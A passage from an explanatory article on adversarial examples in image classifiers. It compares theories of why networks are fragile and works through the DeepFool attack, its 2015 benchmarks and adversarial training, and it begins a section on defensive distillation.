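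They then measured the ratio on 1,000 images for each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average ratio was within 10 per cent of √(d/m). The distances are upper bounds because they came from a method similar to DeepFool, but overestimating both by the same factor would not change the ratio.

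The formula also roughly fits the 2013 results. For the two MNIST networks, it predicts that random noise needs a length of 45 to 50 to cause errors. Noise with a length of about 28 (a standard deviation of 1) caused errors on about half the digits. The prediction is somewhat high, perhaps because L-BFGS overstated the minimal distances and because noise can cross into any of nine other classes.

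The formula doesn't determine how close the boundary is to the images. A flat boundary could be far from every image, and both distances would then be large.

### Boundary tilting

The calculation for 784 and 150,528 inputs kept the correct class's lead at 10 as the image grew. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to this kind of assumption in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The score is also a sum over all the pixels, so if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score and the shift both grow in proportion to n and their ratio stays the same.

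To check this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. The perturbations needed to make them misclassify 99 per cent of the digits had an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Dividing by the side length gives 0.16 per pixel for both, so the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many inputs. Enlarging a digit adds no detail, however, and the result might be different for larger photographs that contain more detail.

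Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, a clearly visible change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels, with an L2 length of about 35. The problem is both linear and high-dimensional, so these two properties can't be sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

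Tanay and Griffin's alternative starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose two classes are centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. The vertical boundary x₁ = 0 separates them at a distance of 1 from each centre. Tilting it by 81 degrees about the origin leaves nearly every image on the correct side but reduces the distance to cos 81°, about 0.16. Training on such data therefore does little to favour the first boundary over the second. In an example with variances of 1 and 0.000001, they calculate that tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the data.

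In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, such as weight decay, reduced the tilt and weakened the adversarial examples. This agrees with the effect of weight decay on the linear classifiers of 2013. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and the extension to deep networks is more speculative. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt, so that an attacker has to change an image in directions in which real images vary.

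### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks are fragile because they use patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse. Such a pattern might be a faint texture slightly more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. A person would not notice the texture, but training a network only to label images correctly does nothing to stop the network from using it.

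Their main evidence is a training experiment, which Gorton and Lewis (2025) list in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* among the facts that any explanation has to account for. The training set consists of images perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled with that class. For example, an image of a dog, perturbed to make a network classify it as a cat, is labelled "cat". Although the labels look wrong to a person, a network trained on these images learns to classify ordinary images correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain information about what cats look like, rather than merely exploiting accidents of one network's training.

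### Interference between features

The 2025 work on superposition examines the network's internal representations. Researchers often assume that a layer represents each feature, a property such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that activating one feature also shifts the others a little.

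On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 shifts the target by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic for pixels.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability fell at one point, where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they could test only this effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into separate features,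 reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign of less superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. With a third as many dimensions as classes, PGD found adversarial examples. Their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). Perturbations transferred between networks 98 per cent of the time when the training data forced the networks to have similar overlaps,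 and 5 per cent of the time when the data did not constrain the overlaps.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the last layer before the ten class scores to different widths. The overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but may not be necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with spare capacity.

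### Concentration of measure

The explanations so far concern what a network has learned, so a better network might avoid the problem. Shafahi and colleagues argued in 2019 that high dimension can make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Their theorem relies on concentration of measure, which here means that almost all of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies close to any region that fills at least half the cube.

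Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the theorem as follows. Take a class whose images lie in the unit cube with a probability density of at most U, and a classifier that assigns this class less than half of the cube. The probability that a random image from the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, is at least

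1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3 per cent. The formula does not include the number of pixels, so a perturbation of the same length is enough in any dimension. Spread over an MNIST digit, a perturbation of length 1 typically changes each pixel by 0.036. In a photograph with 150,528 inputs, the typical change is 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step.

But U = 1 describes a class spread evenly over the whole cube, and almost every point in the cube is an image of pure static. If a class occupies only a small part of the cube, its density there must be high, so U must be large. A large enough U makes the bound negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

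### The same images at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked that assumption in June 2026 and measured how vulnerability changes with dimension. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 artificial images that a classifier must trace to one of ten image generators. They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the content stayed the same while the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 480,000.

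To estimate how much of the cube a class fills, they enclosed its images in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which they vary most. The box's volume was e^(−λn), where λ was positive for every class and grew with resolution. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. U is therefore at least e^(λn), which grows exponentially with n, but the theorem needs U to stay bounded. Even with the smallest λ they report, 0.66, the bound would be useful only for typical changes of nearly half the pixel range. The volumes are rough, because the method requires more images than inputs and most of the images were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies, but the error would have to be enormous for the bound to be useful.

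Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks of four architectures, each undefended and with three defences. They attacked them with a version of PGD that takes very small steps and stops at the first wrong label. The table gives the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The L2 lengths follow from these figures.

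| Dataset | Squared change, 64 pixels | Squared change, 400 pixels | Factor of decrease | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 23 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

On VegSeed, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes, both adversarially trained. For the ResNet-50 alone, the squared change fell by a factor of 5.6, not 15.

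Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. The change per pixel does shrink and become harder to see, but the L2 distance increased on all three datasets. If the enlarged images had behaved like Tanay and Griffin's digits, the change per pixel would have stayed the same and the L2 length would have grown by a factor of 6.25, but it grew by factors of only 1.3 to 2.7. Real detail therefore seems to have an effect that enlargement alone does not, but whether a classifier at high resolution counts as less robust depends on the measure. All the distances are upper bounds, and the study does not show whether the attack came equally close to the minimum at every resolution.

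Targeted attacks needed larger perturbations than untargeted ones. At 64 pixels, their squared change, averaged over the target classes, was 3.5 to 3.8 times as large. At 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 2.25 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30 but rose to 3.9 for ResynthDB. Since these ratios compare squares, a targeted perturbation was between 1.5 and 2 times as long. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the relative difference vanishes as dimension grows, but the proof again assumes a bounded density, so it does not apply to these images.

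### Which explanations are compatible

The linear explanation and the square-root law for random noise describe the same geometry. In both, a worst-case perturbation adds up many small effects that would cancel under random noise. Neither fits the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

Boundary tilting doesn't require non-linearity either. Tanay and Griffin use a black-and-white example to refute the claim that linearity and dimension are sufficient to make a classifier fragile. The example doesn't refute the weaker claim that near-linear networks with many inputs are fragile when their weights point in directions in which images hardly vary. Tilting then explains how the weights come to point in those directions.

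Fragile patterns can be one cause of tilt, because a direction in which images vary little may still help to predict the label. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that comes only from overfitting. The training experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that at least some tilt is useful, since a network could not learn to recognise cats from perturbations that reflected only overfitting.

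Superposition is compatible with all of these explanations, and Stevinson and colleagues present it as a complement to them. They disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about whether a feature is fragile in itself, and think the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, but the correlation of 0.16 in the widest CIFAR-10 network gives this little support.

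Tilting and superposition may also have different implications for weight decay. Weight decay increased the distance to the boundary in linear classifiers, but in the vision transformers it reduced the representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6 and made attacks follow the overlaps more closely. Stevinson and colleagues warn that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. They measured the pattern of the attacks, not the distance to the boundary, so both findings could be right.

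Only the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable conflicts with the other explanations, because it implies that better training cannot remove them. The claim assumes a bounded density, and that assumption fails on the images tested in 2026, but this does not prove that a robust classifier exists for them. A robust classifier would also require the classes to lie far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard as generally intractable to check for real images.

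## DeepFool

If a network is nearly linear around an image, the distance formula for linear classifiers should give roughly the image's distance to the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based an attack called DeepFool on this idea. They posted it online in November 2015 and presented it in 2016 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. DeepFool uses the formula to compute a step, moves the image by that step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. On the four networks where they compared it with L-BFGS, DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations in less than a thirtieth of the time. This made it practical to estimate the distance to the boundary for whole test sets and large networks.

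### The algorithm for two classes

Suppose the sign of f(x) decides between two classes. For a linear f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². A neural network has no fixed weights that link the pixels to the score, but it does have a gradient at each point. Near the current point xᵢ,

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r.

The right-hand side is a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of w. Its boundary is flat and lies at a distance of |f(xᵢ)|/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂ from xᵢ. The shortest step to it is

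rᵢ = −f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the score and the gradient at the new point, and takes another. It stops as soon as the sign of f changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all the steps. If the classifier is linear, the first step lands exactly on the boundary. On the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps.

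The steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which pushes the image across. This lengthens the perturbation by 2 per cent even when the last step had already crossed the boundary.

DeepFool doesn't require the user to set a step size, whereas L-BFGS needs a search over the constant c and the fast gradient sign method needs a value for ε. DeepFool calculates the length of each step from the score and the gradient, so a larger lead in the score or a smaller gradient gives a longer step.

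### A curved boundary

At the input (0, 1), the function f(x) = x₁ + x₂² equals 1. The boundary is the parabola x₁ = −x₂². The gradient is (1, 2x₂), which at the input is (1, 2), with a squared length of 5. The first step is −(1, 2)/5 = (−0.2, −0.4). It leads to (−0.2, 0.6), where f = −0.2 + 0.36 = 0.16.

| Steps taken | Point | f | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
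| 1 | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.447 |
| 2 | (−0.2656, 0.5213) | 0.0062 | 0.547 |
| 3 | (−0.2685, 0.5182) | 0.00001 | 0.552 |

The score falls quickly but never reaches zero. The linear approximation of this f leaves out only the square of the change in x₂, so f equals that square after each step, which is 0.4² = 0.16 after the first and 0.0787² = 0.0062 after the second. The label changes only with the final enlargement, which multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 and brings f to about −0.015.

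The squared distance from (0, 1) to a point on the parabola is x₂⁴ + (x₂ − 1)², which is smallest when 2x₂³ + x₂ = 1, at x₂ ≈ 0.590. The nearest boundary point is therefore (−0.348, 0.590), and the true minimum distance is 0.538. DeepFool's perturbation is 2.6 per cent longer than this minimum before the enlargement and 4.6 per cent longer after it.

DeepFool's endpoint is practically on the boundary, but its perturbation fails the perpendicularity test by about 15 degrees. At the input, the slope in x₂ is twice the slope in x₁, so the first step changes x₂ twice as much. The slope in x₂ then weakens as x₂ falls, so changing x₁ more and x₂ less would have given a smaller perturbation. DeepFool cannot make that correction because its formula gives the shortest step from the current point and doesn't use the original input.

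### Several classes

With several classes, DeepFool applies the linear rule for finding the nearest boundary at every step, using gradients in place of weights. Let c be the original label. For each rival class k, DeepFool computes

- the score gap f′ₖ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ), which is negative as long as c leads, and
- the gradient of that gap, w′ₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ).

The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest estimate and takes the step |f′ₖ|w′ₖ/‖w′ₖ‖₂² towards that boundary. It stops when a class other than c has the highest score.

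The nearest class can change from one step to the next. Suppose the estimated distances to a second and a third class are 1 and 0.5. DeepFool moves 0.5 towards the third class. The slopes are different at the new point, and the estimates are now 0.2 for the second class and 0.3 for the third, so the next step goes towards the second class. If the two steps are at right angles and the second one reaches the boundary, the total perturbation has length √(0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54. This total includes the first step even if it contributed little to reaching the second class.

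Each step needs a gradient for every class, so ten for MNIST and 1,000 for the ImageNet networks. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a widely used collection of attacks, including a version of DeepFool that lets users set the number of classes to test against and the maximum number of steps. Testing fewer classes saves time, but the search misses the nearest boundary if it belongs to a class left out. DeepFool, unlike L-BFGS, works only as an untargeted attack, according to the report.

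### Other norms

The calculation also works for other norms, as long as each step is the shortest in the norm concerned. For the norm with exponent p, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set q = p/(p − 1) and choose the class with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖_q. The change to each pixel is then

|f′ₖ| · |w′|^(q−1) · sign(w′)/‖w′ₖ‖_q^q,

where w′ is that pixel's entry in w′ₖ. With p = 2 this is the step given above. For L-infinity, q is 1, and every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₁ in the direction that closes the gap. In the linear example f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, that is 10/7 for both entries, as before. For L1 the formula holds only as a limit, in which all of the change goes to the pixel with the steepest slope.

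With two classes, DeepFool's first L-infinity step has the same direction as the fast gradient sign method's step. But DeepFool computes the step's length from each image's score gap, while the fast gradient sign method uses the same ε for every image. DeepFool also recomputes the direction if the first step doesn't cross the decision boundary.

### Newton's method

With a single input t, the DeepFool step is −f(t)/f′(t), where f′(t) is the slope of f. This is Newton's method, the standard way to solve f(t) = 0 by following the tangent to where it reaches zero. For an image, f(x) = 0 is one equation in hundreds or thousands of unknowns. Such an equation is underdetermined and usually has infinitely many solutions, which here make up the decision boundary.

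The linearised equation also has infinitely many solutions, so Newton's method needs a rule for choosing among them. Fassino and Torrente (2010), in *Simple Varieties for Empirical Points*, describe the normal flow algorithm, which takes the solution with the smallest L2 norm. For two classes this is exactly DeepFool, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge, citing a convergence analysis by Walker and Watson. Fassino and Torrente restate that analysis as a theorem. By this theorem, the steps converge to a point where f = 0 if the gradient is never too short and does not change too abruptly, and if f is close enough to zero at the start.

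*Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method* (Polyak and Tremba, 2017) gives a simple version of the condition. Let μ be the gradient's minimum length and L its maximum rate of change. Full Newton steps are guaranteed to converge only if |f| at the start is at most 2μ²/L. In the parabola example, the gradient has length at least 1 everywhere and changes at a rate of 2, so the limit is 2 × 1²/2 = 1, exactly the value of f where the search starts. For most practical problems μ is hard to estimate, so nobody can check the condition in advance for a large network.

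Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the steps reach the boundary. Polyak and Tremba state that the solution need not be the closest one to the starting point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a similar convergence result for DeepFool itself and add that convergence does not make the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that their algorithm for several classes "operates in a greedy way" and is not guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation either. A greedy algorithm makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. They add that the perturbations were very small in practice and "are believed to be good approximations" of the minimal one.

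### A step past the wrong boundary

The parabola gave a quality gap of a few per cent, but the gap can be much larger. Consider a classifier with one input,

f(t) = (1 − t)(t + 0.7)e^(−t),

and start at t = 0. Between −0.7 and 1 the score is positive, and outside that interval it is negative. The nearest boundary point is −0.7, at a distance of 0.7, and the other is at 1.

At t = 0 the score is 0.7 and the slope is −0.4, so DeepFool moves right by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The score there is about −0.32, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops after one step. The perturbation is 2.5 times as long as the minimal one, or 2.55 times after the final enlargement.

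This result combines two errors. One is that DeepFool overshot the boundary at 1, because the score falls more steeply there than at the starting point. Searching between 0 and 1.75 for the point where the label changes would correct this and reduce the distance to 1. Shorter steps would also help, as in the damped version of Newton's method that Polyak and Tremba analyse, which multiplies each step by a factor below 1. Halving every step in this example gives 0.875, then 0.935, and later steps approach 1.

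Neither correction finds the boundary at −0.7. To the left of the starting point, the score rises to about 0.735 at t = −0.16 before falling to zero. The slope at t = 0 doesn't show the later fall, so any method that always moves downhill from there moves right, away from this boundary. To find it, an attack would have to start from several points or use information other than the local slope.

The function is artificial, and its single input can move in only two directions. Experiments are needed to show whether DeepFool makes similar errors on real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could only compare their attack with other attacks, because they could not compute the true minimal perturbations for their networks.

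### The 2015 comparison

DeepFool was tested on six networks, two for each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the photographs of the 2012 ImageNet competition. The two LeNets are small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Network in Network (NIN) is also convolutional but somewhat larger. FC500-150-10 has fully connected layers. The ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, were pre-trained.

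DeepFool measures robustness by dividing the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of the image and averaging this ratio over the test images (the validation images for ImageNet). A value of 0.2 means that the perturbation was, on average, a fifth as long as the image vector.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
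| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

DeepFool had the lowest average perturbation size on every network. Each successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so a lower average is a better estimate. The L-BFGS perturbations were 4 to 30 per cent longer. On FC500-150-10 and NIN, the difference is one unit in the last printed digit, so the two methods are nearly tied there.

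Part of that difference may also come from the limits on pixel values. The original L-BFGS attack keeps pixels within the valid range, but DeepFool as published does not. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so a perturbation that can push them below the minimum value has more freedom than one that must produce a valid image. If the L-BFGS runs enforced the limits, their optimization problem was slightly harder.

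The fast gradient sign method's perturbations were about 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's on the four smaller networks and 13 and 25 times as long on the two ImageNet networks. The two attacks gave opposite robustness rankings for the ImageNet networks. On the MNIST LeNet, the average fast gradient sign perturbation was as long as the digit image.

Part of this is due to using one ε for nearly the whole dataset, rather than to worse directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest ε that made a network misclassify 90 per cent of the images. In the earlier example of ten images, the minimal distances ranged from 0 to 2.0, with a mean of 0.56. An attack that used the best direction for every image but the same length for all of them would need a length of 1.1 to get nine misclassified, almost twice the mean. A fairer test would have let ε vary from image to image, though on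 some datasets the method never reached 100 per cent misclassification, however large ε became.

The choice of norm also put the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because the method is designed for L-infinity and so spreads the change evenly. A second comparison used L-infinity for both attacks, and the table again gives the size of the perturbation relative to the image.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Ratio |
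|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

DeepFool was still clearly ahead, but by a factor of two to three.

### Run times

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 110 ms | 20 ms | over 4 s |
| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 50 ms | 10 ms | over 2 s |
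| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 1,100 ms | 180 ms | over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 220 ms | 50 ms | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 510 ms | 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 800 ms | 80 ms | – |

These times are for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the four smaller networks on a 2015 laptop without using a graphics processor, and the two ImageNet networks on an inexpensive graphics card, so not all the rows are comparable. Within each row, DeepFool took about 4 to 10 times as long as the fast gradient sign method, and L-BFGS took at least 30 times as long as DeepFool. At 50 seconds an image, L-BFGS would take almost six days to attack the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, while DeepFool would take about three hours.

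They give no L-BFGS results for ImageNet, and they say that the method does not scale to large datasets.

### Distances on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their ImageNet results as the first quantitative evaluation of robustness on that dataset. They conclude that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image can fool a state-of-the-art network. Their own figures are somewhat larger, about 1/370 of the image's norm for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet, so the factor of 1,000 is correct only as an order of magnitude.

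On this measure, the MNIST LeNet looks about 100 times as robust as GoogLeNet. Much of the difference comes from dividing by the L2 length of the image. A photograph with 150,528 inputs and a typical value of 0.5 has a length of about 194, many times that of a small, mostly black digit. If we assume a length of 194, GoogLeNet's 0.0019 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.4 and CaffeNet's 0.0027 to about 0.5.

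The 2013 distortion figure for AlexNet gives an L2 length of about 2.5. DeepFool's estimate for CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, is about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because it depends on the assumed brightness and on how each group scaled its images. The 2013 attack was also targeted, while DeepFool could stop at the nearest wrong label. Even so, 2.5 is probably several times the distance to AlexNet's decision boundary.

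Accuracy and robustness were not consistently related across the six networks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the more accurate network of each pair had the shorter average distance to the decision boundary, as estimated by DeepFool, but on MNIST it had the longer one.

### Training on DeepFool's examples

A fast attack can also supply training examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) using only perturbed images, made with either DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method. They halved the previous learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the coefficients. For comparison, they also trained each network for five more epochs on the original images. They used the same perturbed images throughout, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had kept replacing theirs as the network changed.

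Training on DeepFool's examples increased the average distance that DeepFool found by about 50 per cent for the MNIST networks and by about 40 per cent for NIN. NIN's distance rose only from 0.023 to about 0.032, so the perturbations remained very small. Most of the networks' gain came within a few extra epochs, and the distance had already increased significantly after one. Training on fast gradient sign examples sometimes reduced the distance instead.

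The errors on ordinary test images followed the same pattern.

| Network | Original images | DeepFool examples | Fast gradient sign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| FC500-150-10 (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Extra training on fast gradient sign examples made every network less accurate and almost doubled NIN's error. DeepFool's examples seem to have made all four slightly more accurate, but this is uncertain because the errors listed for original images are identical to those of the networks before any extra training. In an earlier version of the paper, which gives errors for the first extra epoch, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported an error of 20.5 per cent for the CIFAR-10 LeNet after extra training on original images, and 20.0 per cent with DeepFool's examples.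 Most of the improvement from 22.6 per cent may therefore have come from training for longer. In that version NIN did worse with DeepFool's examples, with an error of 12.6 per cent against 11.5.

Goodfellow and colleagues had reported the opposite effect for their own method, with adversarial training lowering their MNIST error from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the set-up, since Goodfellow's group had changed the training loss, whereas the DeepFool experiments only continued training on perturbed images.

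### Magnified perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that training on fast gradient sign examples made a network easier to fool because the perturbations were too large. A network trained on heavily distorted images learns about images unlike those in the test set. On MNIST, the distortion can even turn one digit into another, which makes the training label wrong.

To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 1, 2 or 3 before training a network on the perturbed images. The larger the perturbations, the less robust the network became. They also show a handwritten 1 that DeepFool altered so that the network classifies it as a 7. As the perturbation grows, the digit begins to look like a 7 to a person as well, but its training label is still "1".

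This is good evidence that the size of the perturbations matters, because the experiment holds their direction constant. It doesn't prove that size accounts for all of the harm from the fast gradient sign examples, which also differed in direction. A smaller ε might have worked as well as a minimum-norm attack, but the paper doesn't report a test of the fast gradient sign method at the same L2 length as DeepFool.

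Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to make the training examples and to measure the trained networks' robustness. A network can learn to resist one attack while its decision boundary stays where it was, and the DeepFool distances would then rise without any real gain. The same doubt applied to the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues. In both cases, testing with an independent attack would have helped show whether the gain was real.

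### A misleading measurement

The last experiment in the paper compares two ways of measuring robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained NIN further on fast gradient sign examples, this time reducing the learning rate by 90 per cent. After each extra epoch they measured the network's robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and divided each result by the value the same attack had given for the original network.

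The two attacks gave different estimates of the same network's robustness. Measured with DeepFool, robustness fell in the first extra epoch and later rose moderately. The fast gradient sign method did not show the initial loss and showed a much larger benefit from the training, so anyone who used it alone would have concluded that the training worked well from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as evidence that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

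Dividing by the original value was meant to make the comparison fair, but it corrects for an imprecise attack only if the attack overstates every distance by the same factor, which then cancels. The experiment shows that the factor is not constant. Suppose the true distance stays at 1.0 during training, while an attack's estimate rises from 3.0 to 4.5. The measured distance has then improved by 50 per cent, although only the attack's error has grown. Training on an attack's own examples is particularly likely to have this effect, because the network learns to resist that attack.

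DeepFool's distances are also upper bounds, so the same argument applies to them. If DeepFool found a distance of 1.2 before the first epoch and 1.1 after it, while the true distance stayed at 1.0, its measurements would show a decrease that never happened. The comparison shows that at least one of the two attacks gave misleading results, and DeepFool is the more credible because it found shorter perturbations. But the comparison involved only one network and one kind of training, and nobody knew the true distances. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later found that DeepFool's perturbations were often much larger than the minimum on larger networks.

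## Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Defensive distillation trains a neural network to resist adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from about 95 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with a better algorithm and found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Distillation had made the gradients useless to earlier attacks, but the decision boundary was still close to the images.

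### Training at a high temperature

A network's class scores can be any numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T)),

where zᵢ is the score of class i and T is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at T = 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 100. The order of the classes, and so the label, is the same at every temperature.

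Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size, in four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the labels, at the same temperature.
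4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to learn from the probabilities which classes resemble each other, and so avoid overfitting to individual images. They also calculated that, for fixed class scores, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the pixels. They thought the network would stay less sensitive when the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed more analysis.

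### The evidence for the defence

Papernot et al. tested distillation with their own earlier attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount each. For each of 100 images, they tried all nine wrong labels and counted an attempt as successful if the attack reached the chosen label by changing at most 112 input values.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
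|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 82.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 47.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.1% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points but made the gradients extremely small. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation.

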